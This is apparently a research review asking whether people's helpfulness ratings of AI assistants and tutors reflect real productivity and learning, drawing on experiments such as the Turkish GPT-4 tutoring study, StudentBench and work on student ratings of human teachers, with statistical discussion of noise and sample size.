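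Longer use may also make ratings more informative. In *CollabLLM*, ratings of the ordinary model fell as the conversation went on, while ratings of the trained version rose. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) compared two assistants that gave alerts during a time-critical task. Users rated one helpful in 92.9% of scenes and the other in 83.8%, and the gap widened over 20 scenes because opinions of the weaker assistant declined. But experience isn't always enough. The METR developers had worked with AI for many hours and still misjudged its effect on their speed.

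### What task scores leave out

One argument for ratings is that a task score covers only what the researchers chose to record, so two assistants with equal scores may be very different to work with. In *CollabBench* (2026), 15 people played a household-task game with three versions of an AI partner. The researchers had trained one version for efficiency alone and another for both efficiency and considerate behaviour. Both needed fewer steps than the untrained version, but people gave the one trained only for efficiency lower ratings and described it as efficient but cold. The study is very small, but it shows a difference that step counts don't capture.

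Time is an especially incomplete measure of open-ended work. In *MindCopilot* (2026), 30 people wrote with four versions of an AI assistant. The three that offered suggestions as people wrote cut editing time from 46 minutes to between 31 and 33. Users accepted 19% of the suggestions from the simplest of these and 28% from the most adaptive. A writer choosing among the three would learn more from other users' opinions than from the editing times.

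Faster work may also be less valuable. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of their data, which would have taken much longer without AI but isn't important to the project. In its survey, people reported that AI had tripled their speed but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are also opinions, and METR warns that they may be too high. But timing a task can't show whether it was worth doing, and the person who asked for it is often the best judge of that.

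People may also reasonably prefer slower work if it takes less effort. In the 2025 trial, some developers said that working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using the AI code editor after the study ended. Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that they kept using it only because they misjudged their speed. A developer who finishes ten minutes later but less tired may have made a good choice, but the trial's results would show only the delay.

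Satisfaction also affects whether people use an assistant at all. Suppose assistant X saves 10 minutes per task but only 30% of workers use it, while assistant Y saves 6 minutes and 80% use it. Across all workers, X saves an average of 3 minutes per task and Y saves 4.8. A trial that required everyone to use their assigned assistant would favor X.

People can also care about how they reach a result. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), most participants didn't want an AI's help deciding how to divide work between people and AI. Those who explained why mostly said that the decision was simple or that they should make it themselves. Balepur and colleagues accept a version of this argument and warn that training AI only on measured results could become paternalistic.

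These arguments are stronger when people rate an answer by what they value than when they rate it by the result they expect. Someone who gives CodeLlama-34b a low rating because they hate waiting for replies hasn't made a mistake, even if the model saves them a minute per task. But Balepur's participants were choosing the plan they thought would make them faster and more accurate, and the fastest and most accurate could win $50. If the plan they chose didn't do that, they were mistaken.

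Trust is valuable only when the assistant deserves it, and a sense of ease is a good reason to keep a tool only if users know what they lose by using it. The METR developers thought they were saving time, so their decision to keep the editor doesn't show that they would have accepted a 19% slowdown. Researchers could test this by showing people their measured results and then asking for a second rating. If the ratings stayed high, that would be good evidence that people value something the task score doesn't measure.

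## Can help that improves a student's work leave the student knowing less?

For most of the tasks described so far, the finished work was the goal. A programmer who needs a working function is better off when a chatbot writes it, even if the programmer learns nothing. A school exercise is different because the teacher already has the answer and nobody else needs it. Students practice on exercises so that they can later solve similar problems on their own, and a chatbot that does too much of the work can take away that practice.

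### Performance and learning

A student's performance can improve without any extra learning. Performance is how well the student does during practice, with whatever help is available, while learning is a lasting change in what the student can do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants, in which ChatGPT raised essay scores but had no detectable effect on how much knowledge people gained. A teacher who saw only the essays might have concluded that the ChatGPT users had learned more.

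Even if students will nearly always have a chatbot, they still need to learn many skills themselves because later topics depend on them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, give the example of fractions. A calculator can add them, but a student who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra. Unaided ability may not matter much for some other skills, such as long division, which few adults need.

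### A full solution or a hint

Long before chatbots, researchers were asking how much help a computer tutor should give. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called this problem the "assistance dilemma". Students who get too much help don't do the thinking themselves, while those who get too little get stuck.

An example comes from an experiment in a Turkish high school, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues described in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 preprint. One practice problem asked for the equation of the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A chatbot could give the full solution:

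1. The original line can be written as y = (2/3)x + 5/3, so its slope is 2/3.
2. Parallel lines have equal slopes, so the new line also has a slope of 2/3.
3. A line with that slope through (−2, 3) is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2).
4. This simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

Or the chatbot could just ask what the student knows about the slopes of parallel lines. The student then has to remember that the slopes are equal, find the slope and build the equation, as an exam would require. A student who copies the full solution gets the same mark for the exercise without practising any of those steps.

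A hint isn't always better than a full solution, because the best amount of help depends on what the student already knows and how they use the help. A student who has never understood slope can't answer the question and may learn more from reading the solution carefully and then trying another problem. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an early experiment with 274 people, reported a learning gain of 17% from maths help written by ChatGPT, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help.

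### The experiment in Turkey

The final version of the Turkish study is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades.

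The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period:

- **Control:** students used their textbooks and notes, as usual.
- **GPT Base:** students also had a chat window with GPT-4, which had the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it.
- **GPT Tutor:** students had the same chat window, but teachers had supplied GPT-4 with the correct solution and common mistakes. Its instructions told it to give hints and never the full solution.

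The preprint gives the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each chatbot. Out of 100, they are as follows.

| | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

During practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

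The 17% loss is relative and equals 5.4 points out of 100, but its size is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1 to 10 points. This estimate adjusts for students' previous grades, their teacher and other differences. The simpler comparison that the researchers had planned in advance found a loss of 3.5 points.

GPT Tutor's result is in some ways more surprising. Its students had to work from hints and scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but they did no better on the exam. So even with a well-designed tutor, practice scores can greatly overstate how much students have learned.

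### Copying or wrong answers?

GPT Base might have harmed learning by giving students answers to copy or by teaching them mistakes. When the researchers asked it each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so if mistakes caused the harm, the result would mostly not apply to them.

Bastani and colleagues think copying was the main cause. Students using GPT Base most often just asked for the answer or pasted in the question. Students did worse on practice problems where GPT-4 tended to use the wrong method, but not clearly worse on the matching exam problems. GPT-4's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its errors of method, although students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch.

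This analysis doesn't completely rule out errors as a cause. It implies that on problems GPT-4 always got right, GPT Base users would still have lost about 3.5 points on the exam, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Comparing GPT Base with GPT Tutor doesn't settle the question either, because GPT Tutor both withheld the answer and had the correct solution.

Better evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave people a chatbot that had the right answers and would reveal them.

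### Losing the chatbot without warning

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with online workers in the United States. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems. Some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked without it. GPT-5 had the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

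The first experiment exaggerated the loss because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak students from the control group but not those who got their answers from GPT-5, so 97% of the AI group remained, compared with 74% of the control group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short pretest instead. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

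The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. The AI group solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%. Much of that gap may come from people giving up rather than losing ability. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so a student preparing for an exam might have tried harder.

In the second experiment, the researchers also asked people how they had used GPT-5. The 61% of the AI group who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. This fits the idea that the harm comes from copying answers, but people chose how to use the chatbot, and that choice probably reflects their ability or motivation. People who said they had not used GPT-5 at all solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control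 group, and the chatbot can't explain that difference because neither group had its help.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people used AI more when it cost them less, and that those who requested its help did worse once it was no longer available. The second result has the same problem, because people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask for help, so the help may not have caused their worse performance.

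### Programmers learning a new tool

Learning also matters at work when someone will need a skill again. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning a code library that was new to them. According to InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers. They completed two coding tasks with or without an AI assistant and then took a quiz.

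The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, which ran the study. The largest gap was on questions about finding and fixing errors. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, then, the AI users learned less without clearly saving time.

The results again varied with how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. These figures suggest a pattern but can't establish its cause, because the study had only 52 people across several styles of use, and each person chose their own style.

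### When access to AI raised test scores

Other experiments found that students learned more with AI. Kestin and colleagues (2025) reported that students in a college physics course learned more with a structured AI tutor than with active learning in class, a good alternative in which students work on problems and don't just listen. But students chose how long to spend, which makes it harder to separate the tutor's effect from the effect of study time.

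Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used an ordinary chatbot and gave every student the same time limit. The 211 students, at Middlebury College in the United States, had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. One group could use AI, and about two-thirds of that group used the ChatGPT account provided. The other group could use only sources such as Google, Wikipedia and the library website. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. A week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, also without help.

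Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the control group (50.0%), although a difference that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Graders also gave somewhat higher marks to the essays that the AI group wrote unaided, with similar uncertainty.

Cheating may account for some of the first result, because the AI group broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains about a fifth of the gain. Neither the proctors nor the students reported any violations in the second session a week later, so the smaller gain in that session is better evidence of learning.

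Students with access to AI also enjoyed the task more, by 0.58 points on a 0-to-10 scale, though this result is uncertain too. They spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts.

A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the ChatGPT users by whether the chatbot worked with them, did the work for them, or both. The students it worked with still had an advantage on the test a week later. Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted much better essays than the control group in the first session, but their unaided essays a week later were no better. Only 9% of the users, about six students, were in this group.

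### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments whose details are clearest. Differences are in percentage points on an unaided test, and figures in brackets are in standard deviations.

| Study | What AI users did | What the control group did | When the test took place | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Mostly asked for answers | Solved the same problems with books and notes | Same session | −5.4 (−0.19) |
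| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Worked from hints | Solved the same problems with books and notes | Same session | −0.4 (−0.01) |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Mostly asked for answers | Solved the same problems alone | Immediately | −6 (−0.20) |
| Shen and Tamkin | Asked questions or had code written | Wrote the code themselves | After the tasks | −17 (−0.74) |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly asked for explanations | Read, searched and wrote without AI | Same session | +7.2 (+0.28) |
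| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly asked for explanations | Read, searched and wrote without AI | A week later | +3.9 (+0.21) |

The timing of the test doesn't explain why the results differ. Contractor and Reyes found a gain on a same-day test, while the other researchers found losses on theirs. These immediate tests can't show whether the losses would have faded.

How students used the chatbot probably explains more. Contractor and Reyes reviewed six experiments in which researchers randomly steered some users of an AI tool towards learning from it, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when people choose their own style of use. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six experiments, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance made students paste in fewer questions but did not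 improve their exam scores, so changing how students use a chatbot isn't always enough.

The control group's activity also matters. In Turkey, the control group practised problems very similar to those on the exam, so students who copied answers from the AI missed that practice. At Middlebury, the first test asked about facts and concepts. A student who let ChatGPT draft a paragraph lost some writing practice but gained time to read, which was probably better preparation for that test. AI may do the most harm when it replaces the activity that the test measures. No experiment in the table varied this directly, and it doesn't explain why Middlebury students with access to AI also wrote slightly better unaided essays a week later.

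Time spent on the work may explain why results at home differ from those in a laboratory. Students in both groups at Middlebury used nearly all of their 35 minutes. With homework, many students would use AI to finish early. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes describe, the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students scored just as well.

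Contractor and Reyes calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (plausible range 0.08 to 0.29) across 14 other experiments that measured students' unaided performance, so losses are not the usual result. Many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average may not apply to a student using an ordinary chatbot at home.

### Did students notice?

After each exam in Turkey, students answered a short survey. One question was "How much do you think you learned from this whole class session?", with five options from "Nothing at all" to "A great deal". Another was "How well do you think you performed in this quiz?", from "Very Poorly" to "Excellent". Students also rated how useful the practice period had been for solving the exam questions, from "Ineffective" to "Effective".

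Bastani and colleagues analysed the answers with a form of ordinal regression, which measures differences between groups in standard deviations of students' underlying impressions. Compared with the control group, GPT Base users rated how much they had learned 0.08 lower, how well they had done 0.02 lower and how useful the practice had been 0.11 higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. GPT Tutor users rated their exam performance 0.13 higher than the control group did, although they had not done better, and rated the usefulness of the practice 0.27 higher.

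The evidence that GPT Base users didn't notice their loss is weaker for the question about learning than for the other two. Their answers to it leaned slightly towards a loss, and the data are also consistent with a perceived loss as large as the real one (about 0.19 standard deviations). The answers about usefulness, the closest of the three questions to a helpfulness rating, rule out all but a very small drop.

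Students in both AI groups also said they would give up more exam time for AI help than the control group would, by 2.2 minutes for GPT Base and 3.7 for GPT Tutor. This doesn't show that they misjudged their learning, because help during the exam would have raised their scores.

Middlebury students with access to AI scored higher on the first test than the control group but did not notice the gain. They rated their own knowledge almost the same as the control group did (a difference of −0.10 on a scale from 0 to 10). Among those who used AI, 88% called it somewhat or very helpful. That was true on average, but the ratings would not have identified the few students who had AI write their essays and kept no advantage.

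Experience with AI may help students judge how much it affects their scores. After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked students who had been allowed to use AI how much it had changed their score, and asked the control group how much it would have changed theirs. Those allowed to use AI estimated an average gain of 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9, while the control group estimated 25.5. But individual estimates could still have been far off, and students gave them after a test, not while they were working with the chatbot.

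### What a rating during practice can detect

A student in the middle of an exercise can judge whether an explanation was clear, whether a hint helped them continue and whether they enjoyed the work. These judgments are useful because a tutor whose hints nobody understands won't teach much, and students who enjoy studying may do more of it.

The student can't observe how much they would have learned by solving the problem without the chatbot, or what they will remember next week. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial similarly struggled to judge how AI affected their speed. Copying a correct solution can also feel like understanding it, because every step makes sense once someone else has chosen it.

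Ratings could still be useful for some decisions. In Turkey, students rated practice with GPT Tutor at least as useful as practice with GPT Base, so a school choosing between the two on these ratings would probably have picked the one that did less harm. But a school deciding whether to introduce GPT Base at all would have seen no warning, because students who used it found practice about as useful as the control group did. They answered just after an exam on the same material, when they had more evidence about their own learning than they could have had during practice.

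## Do students learn more from the chatbots they rate as helpful?

Answering this question requires helpfulness ratings and unaided test scores from the same students, and few chatbot studies have collected both. Those studies don't show whether students learn more or less from the chatbots they rate higher, mainly because the AI tutors in the largest of them taught about equally well. Research on human teachers is much older and gives clearer reasons to doubt that students learn more from the teachers they rate higher.

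### Ratings of human teachers

In an experiment at Harvard University, physics students learned more when they worked on problems in class than when they listened to a lecture, but they felt that they had learned less. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly split about 150 students into two groups. In one class, the first group listened to a polished lecture in which the instructor solved problems, while the second group tried the same problems in small teams before seeing the solutions. The groups swapped methods for a class on another topic. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a multiple-choice test.

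Students scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on the test after the active classes than after the lectures, but rated their learning more than half a standard deviation lower. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that students judged how much they were learning by how easy the class felt, and solving problems felt harder than following a smooth lecture. Every student experienced both methods, so a group of unusually generous raters can't explain the result. The test came straight after the class, so it doesn't show what students remembered later.

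For the same reason, a chatbot that gives full solutions might feel more helpful than one that gives hints. But in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, Turkish students rated practice with the hint-giving chatbot at least as useful as practice with the ordinary one.

Universities have far more data on ratings of teachers, because most ask students to evaluate their teachers at the end of a course. Researchers usually test these evaluations with multisection studies. They take a large course in which several teachers each teach one section and all students sit the same exam. They then check whether the sections that rated their teachers higher also scored higher.

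*Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (Cohen, 1981) combined 41 such studies, covering 68 courses. The average correlation between a section's overall rating of its teacher and its exam results was 0.43. If that is right, ratings account for about 18% (0.43 squared) of the variation in exam results between sections, which would make them a useful but imperfect guide to good teaching.

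Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) disagreed in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*. They reanalysed Cohen's data and later reviews, and found large correlations in studies with few sections but small ones or none in studies with many. They estimated that ratings account for at most 1% of the variation in learning, a correlation of no more than 0.1. In their own, more complete analysis of multisection studies, they found no significant correlation.

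The number of sections matters because a correlation calculated from a few averages varies widely by chance. If a course has eight sections and ratings have no real connection with learning, a correlation of 0.43 or stronger, positive or negative, would still appear about 29% of the time. If researchers publish positive results more often than negative ones, the average published correlation will be too high.

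Uttl and colleagues have the stronger case, because larger studies are more precise and publication bias explains why the smaller ones found larger correlations. But a correlation near zero doesn't prove that students can't recognise good teaching. If the teachers of a course prepare students about equally well for the exam, ratings have little difference to predict. The same problem arises with AI tutors.

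### An hour with an AI tutor

StudentBench, which Northcutt and colleagues published in September 2026, measured both ratings and learning gains on a much larger scale than the Harvard experiment. The 2,383 participants were adults with a median age of 21. The researchers recruited them through Handshake, a student careers platform whose AI division funded the work. Participants received $50 per session regardless of their score.

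Students first took an unaided 27-question test modelled on either the quantitative or the verbal part of the GRE. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Afterwards they took a second unaided test, matched to the first in topic, format and difficulty. About half of the students took the two tests in the opposite order, so that higher scores on a slightly easier test would not be mistaken for learning.

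Each AI tutor received the student's answers to the first test and used them to plan the hour, write practice problems and teach by chat. The human tutors taught by video call, and all had either written GRE questions for a testing or test-preparation company or tutored for the GRE for at least five years. Students without a tutor reviewed their marked first test and watched assigned videos.

Average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points across the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects. Students with human tutors gained 14.9 points on average, and those without a tutor gained 7.8. After adjustment for starting scores, students of all the AI tutors combined gained about 6 points more than students without a tutor (plausible range 4 to 8). Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring were equally effective, because any difference was probably smaller than the margin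 of about 4 points they had set.

That conclusion may not apply to other kinds of tutoring. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI maths tutoring was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. StudentBench also had no group that did practice problems alone for an hour, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the conversation.

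The table shows the average helpfulness ratings (out of 5) and learning gains for five of the 12 AI tutors, including the two with the highest gains. Students gave the ratings before the second test.

| AI tutor | Average helpfulness rating | Average learning gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 4.15 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 4.11 | 16.0 |
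| Claude Opus 5 | 4.01 | 12.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.88 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.76 | 15.7 |

GPT-5.5 Pro had the lowest rating of the five tutors and the second-highest gain of all 12. It typically took 31 seconds to reply, so students may have rated it lower because of the wait. Across these five tutors, the correlation between rating and gain is −0.04, but with only five averages, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.9.

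Northcutt and colleagues tested how learning gains related to cost, reply time, the number of messages and the amount of practice, but they published no test relating gains to helpfulness ratings. They have released their anonymised data, so other researchers could run one, though the choice of method would matter a great deal.

### Why the tutors' averages reveal so little

The study didn't detect any differences in learning between the AI tutors (p = .755, after correction for related tests), so correlating all 12 average ratings with the 12 average gains would reveal little.

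Chance could easily have produced the 3.9-point gap between the highest and lowest gains. Each tutor's average gain has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which means it typically differs from that tutor's true average by about that much. If all 12 tutors were equally good, the best and worst averages would still differ by about 3.9 points in a typical study of this size. A correlation between ratings and these gains would therefore largely measure how ratings relate to chance differences in the gains.

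Detecting small differences in learning takes many more students than most studies can recruit. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two tutors, the number of students that each tutor needs is about

15.7 × (standard deviation of gains)² / (difference)².

In StudentBench, students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16.4 points, because some improved a great deal and others did worse on the second test. The study had between 153 and 179 sessions for each of the 12 tutors, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,050 students per tutor, which for 12 tutors would cost $630,000 in payments to students alone.

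Two percentage points are about half a question on a 27-question test, but they are also a third of the benefit that AI tutoring added in this study, so a school choosing a tutor for thousands of students might reasonably care about them. Adjusting for students' starting scores somewhat reduces the number of students needed to detect a difference this small, and a longer test would reduce it further.

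Even if researchers measured every tutor's effect perfectly, 12 tutors would be too few to estimate the correlation precisely. With 12 tutors, a correlation must be above about 0.58 or below about −0.58 to be statistically significant. A better experiment would include tutors that researchers expect to differ widely, such as one that gives away every answer and one that never does. The Harvard experiment could detect a conflict between ratings and learning with only 150 students because it compared two very different ways of teaching.

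### Comparing students is not comparing tutors

Researchers could instead correlate ratings with learning gains across individual students, which would show whether students who give higher ratings learn more. But a school choosing a chatbot needs to know whether the chatbot with the higher average rating produces more learning, and the two questions can have conflicting answers.

Suppose that tutors X and Y each teach two equal groups of students.

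| | Rating | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor X, less satisfied students | 4 | 8 |
| Tutor X, more satisfied students | 5 | 12 |
| Tutor Y, less satisfied students | 3 | 12 |
| Tutor Y, more satisfied students | 4 | 16 |

With either tutor, the more satisfied students learn 4 points more than the less satisfied ones. A teacher could therefore use a low rating to find students who need extra help. But X has the higher average rating (4.5 against 3.5) and the lower average gain (10 against 14), so a school that chose by ratings would choose the worse tutor. A researcher who ignored which tutor each student had would find zero correlation between ratings and gains across all students.

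StudentBench contains a real example of the difference, though for reply speed rather than ratings. Northcutt and colleagues compared quantitative sessions, controlling for the AI tutor. Students sent about 5 fewer messages when replies took 10 seconds longer. Those who sent 10 more messages solved about half a practice problem more on their first attempt, and those who solved 10 more problems gained 5.6 points more. All three links were statistically significant. Yet across the 12 tutors, the correlation between reply time and learning gain was −0.01.

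These results are compatible because the links between them are weak. Multiplied together, they imply that a student loses only about 0.15 points from a 10-second delay. The links also may not be causal, since students who learn quickly would solve more practice problems and gain more even if the practice had no effect. The researchers found these links in an exploratory search through many possible measures, and the links were not significant in the verbal sessions.

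A correlation between ratings and gains across students would be similarly hard to interpret. Students in a good mood might rate the tutor higher and also concentrate better on the test. Students with low starting scores have more room to improve, and they might also be more grateful for help. Researchers can adjust for starting scores but not for everything else that affects both a student's rating and their progress.

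### How noise hides a relationship

Both ratings and learning gains are noisy, and noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Statisticians call this attenuation. The expected size of the measured correlation is

true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of gains).

Suppose the true correlation between helpfulness and learning is 0.5, the ratings have a reliability of 0.4, and the learning gains have a reliability of 0.5. The measured correlation will be about 0.5 × √0.2, or 0.22. A researcher who didn't allow for measurement error would conclude that ratings account for 5% of the variation in learning, although the figure would be 25% with perfect measurements.

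A reliability of 0.4 is plausible for a single rating, since one tutor's scores in Cho and colleagues' study had a reliability of about 0.43. A reliability of 0.5 may look low for a test, but a learning gain is the difference between two test scores and contains the errors of both. If the two tests are equally reliable and their scores equally spread out, the reliability of the gain is

(reliability of each test − correlation between the tests) / (1 − correlation between the tests).

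If good tests given before and after the lesson each have a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the gains have a reliability of only 0.5. Most of the reliable differences between students' scores reflect how strong the students already were, and subtracting one score from the other removes those differences.

Luck alone can produce large apparent gains and losses. If a student has an even chance of answering each of 27 questions correctly, and neither learns nor forgets anything between tests, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 9.6 percentage points. The difference between two such scores will have a standard deviation of about 13.6 points. Real students' scores vary slightly less because they find some questions easy and others hard, but luck probably still accounts for much of the 16.4-point spread in StudentBench's gains.

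Because of attenuation, a small correlation between ratings and learning isn't enough reason to dismiss ratings. But correcting for attenuation can't make a correlation of zero positive, and attenuation can't explain the Harvard result, where ratings and test scores moved in opposite directions.

With enough students, researchers can still detect a weak correlation across them. About 160 students give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22. If most of StudentBench's 2,139 AI sessions include a rating, researchers could detect one as small as about 0.06. The study is therefore large enough to show whether satisfied students learned more, but too small to show whether higher-rated tutors taught more.

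When researchers compare tutors, averaging over 160 students makes both ratings and gains steadier, but the reliability of the average gains also depends on how much the tutors really differ. If they all teach equally well, the differences between their average gains are just noise, however many students each tutor has.

### Experts saw differences that the tests did not

Experts did find clear differences in the quality of the AI tutors' lesson plans. For a separate part of StudentBench, Northcutt and colleagues recruited 51 people who had written GRE questions or tutored students for the GRE, none of whom had tutored students in the study. The experts saw a student's marked first test and two lesson plans by different AI tutors, without the tutors' names. They compared the plans on eight criteria, such as whether the plan addressed the student's mistakes, whether it put the most important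 concepts first and whether the practice problems were correct.

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn 2,028 of these reviews into rankings, counting a strong preference twice as much as a slight one. In lesson planning, experts' preferences distinguished Opus 5 from nine of the 12 other versions in the comparison. That number fell to eight when the researchers accounted for some experts contributing many reviews.

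The experts' preferences therefore separated the tutors much more clearly than the learning gains did. But neither clear differences between tutors nor close agreement between raters is enough to show that a measure is valid. Northcutt and colleagues note that some models that scored poorly on their measures of teaching quality still produced learning gains as large as those from human tutors.

The mismatch has several possible explanations. The experts didn't judge the conversations, and a good lesson plan helps only if the tutor follows it well. Students may also have learned mainly from the practice problems, which every tutor provided. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies partly made up for weaker teaching by encouraging students to practise more. The experts may also have correctly identified differences that were too small to detect with 160 students per tutor, or that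 would matter over a semester but not in an hour.

Student disputes suggest that the experts' ratings reflected real differences in accuracy. Students could press a button to dispute the marking of a practice problem. Across 12 tutors in the quantitative sessions, those whose examples experts considered more accurate also had fewer disputes (rank correlation about 0.90). The correlation was weaker in the verbal sessions (0.41) and not significant. A dispute doesn't prove that an answer was wrong, but experts and students were probably noticing some of the same errors. These errors were rare, which may be why differences in accuracy had no visible effect on learning. Students disputed only 2.4% of the quantitative problems they answered.

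The researchers also used software to check transcripts for six patterns that research on learning recommends, such as asking students to explain their reasoning or to attempt a problem early. These checks have the same weakness as the experts' preferences, because nobody has shown that tutors with more of these patterns produced larger gains in this study. The checks also reward particular wording. One counts any tutor message of at least 140 words that follows a student's reply and contains a solution, whether or not the student needed it.

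### A preferred assistant that did more of the work

Students may prefer an assistant because it does more for them. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026) studied students learning to write unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. Some students could use a general AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which would write the tests for them. Others used TestCompass, a tutor that points out behaviour the student hasn't tested but never writes the test.

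Students gave the general assistants an average helpfulness rating of 4.7 out of 5 and TestCompass 3.3. All ten users of a general assistant rated it 4 or 5, compared with three of the eight TestCompass users. This difference was statistically significant despite the small number of students.

Each student wrote tests for two programs, one that controls a Mars rover and one that keeps score in bowling. The table shows the quality of their tests. Requirement coverage is the share of a program's required behaviours that the tests checked. For mutation coverage, software planted small faults in the program and counted how many the tests detected.

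| | TestCompass | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement coverage, Mars rover | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Requirement coverage, bowling | 89.4% | 96.2% |
| Mutation coverage, Mars rover | 79.2% | 84.9% |
| Mutation coverage, bowling | 80.8% | 91.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, which Fang and colleagues take to mean that perceived helpfulness may not fully reflect an assistant's effectiveness. But all four averages favor the general assistants, and a comparison of eight students with ten can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The general assistants may have produced better tests, in which case the students' ratings matched the quality of the finished work.

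The study can't show which group learned more, because students never wrote tests without help. The TestCompass group did get more practice, spending an average of 27 minutes writing and revising tests for the bowling program, compared with 9 minutes for the other group, who spent more time consulting their assistants. Both groups rated their own knowledge of testing at 3.0 out of 5 before and after the study. One student assigned to TestCompass used only a general assistant, so the researchers counted that student with the general group, which slightly weakens the random assignment.

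Students were less favorable to the general assistants when the researchers asked how willing they would be to recommend their tool to future students. The averages were nearly equal, 3.6 for general AI and 3.4 for TestCompass. Three of the ten general AI users rated their assistant as very helpful but gave it only a 1 or 2 for recommendation. They may have been thinking about what would help another student learn, though the researchers didn't report the students' reasons. Asking students whether they would recommend a chatbot to someone who has to learn the subject might therefore be more informative than asking only whether it helped.

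Fang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bassner and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT, no AI, and an AI tutor given the details of a programming exercise. Students differed in which assistant they preferred, but the groups' learning gains did not differ significantly. As in StudentBench, students may have valued something other than learning, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

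### Help that students don't use

Defenders of ratings can reply that students, like office workers, get no benefit from a chatbot they stop using. Even if students can't judge how much they are learning, their ratings may predict whether they will keep using the chatbot.

According to NSSA, a Stanford University programme on tutoring, many students who receive an AI tutor don't engage with it. Students who used one AI tutoring program averaged only two to five minutes a week on it, far less than the amount researchers associate with academic gains.

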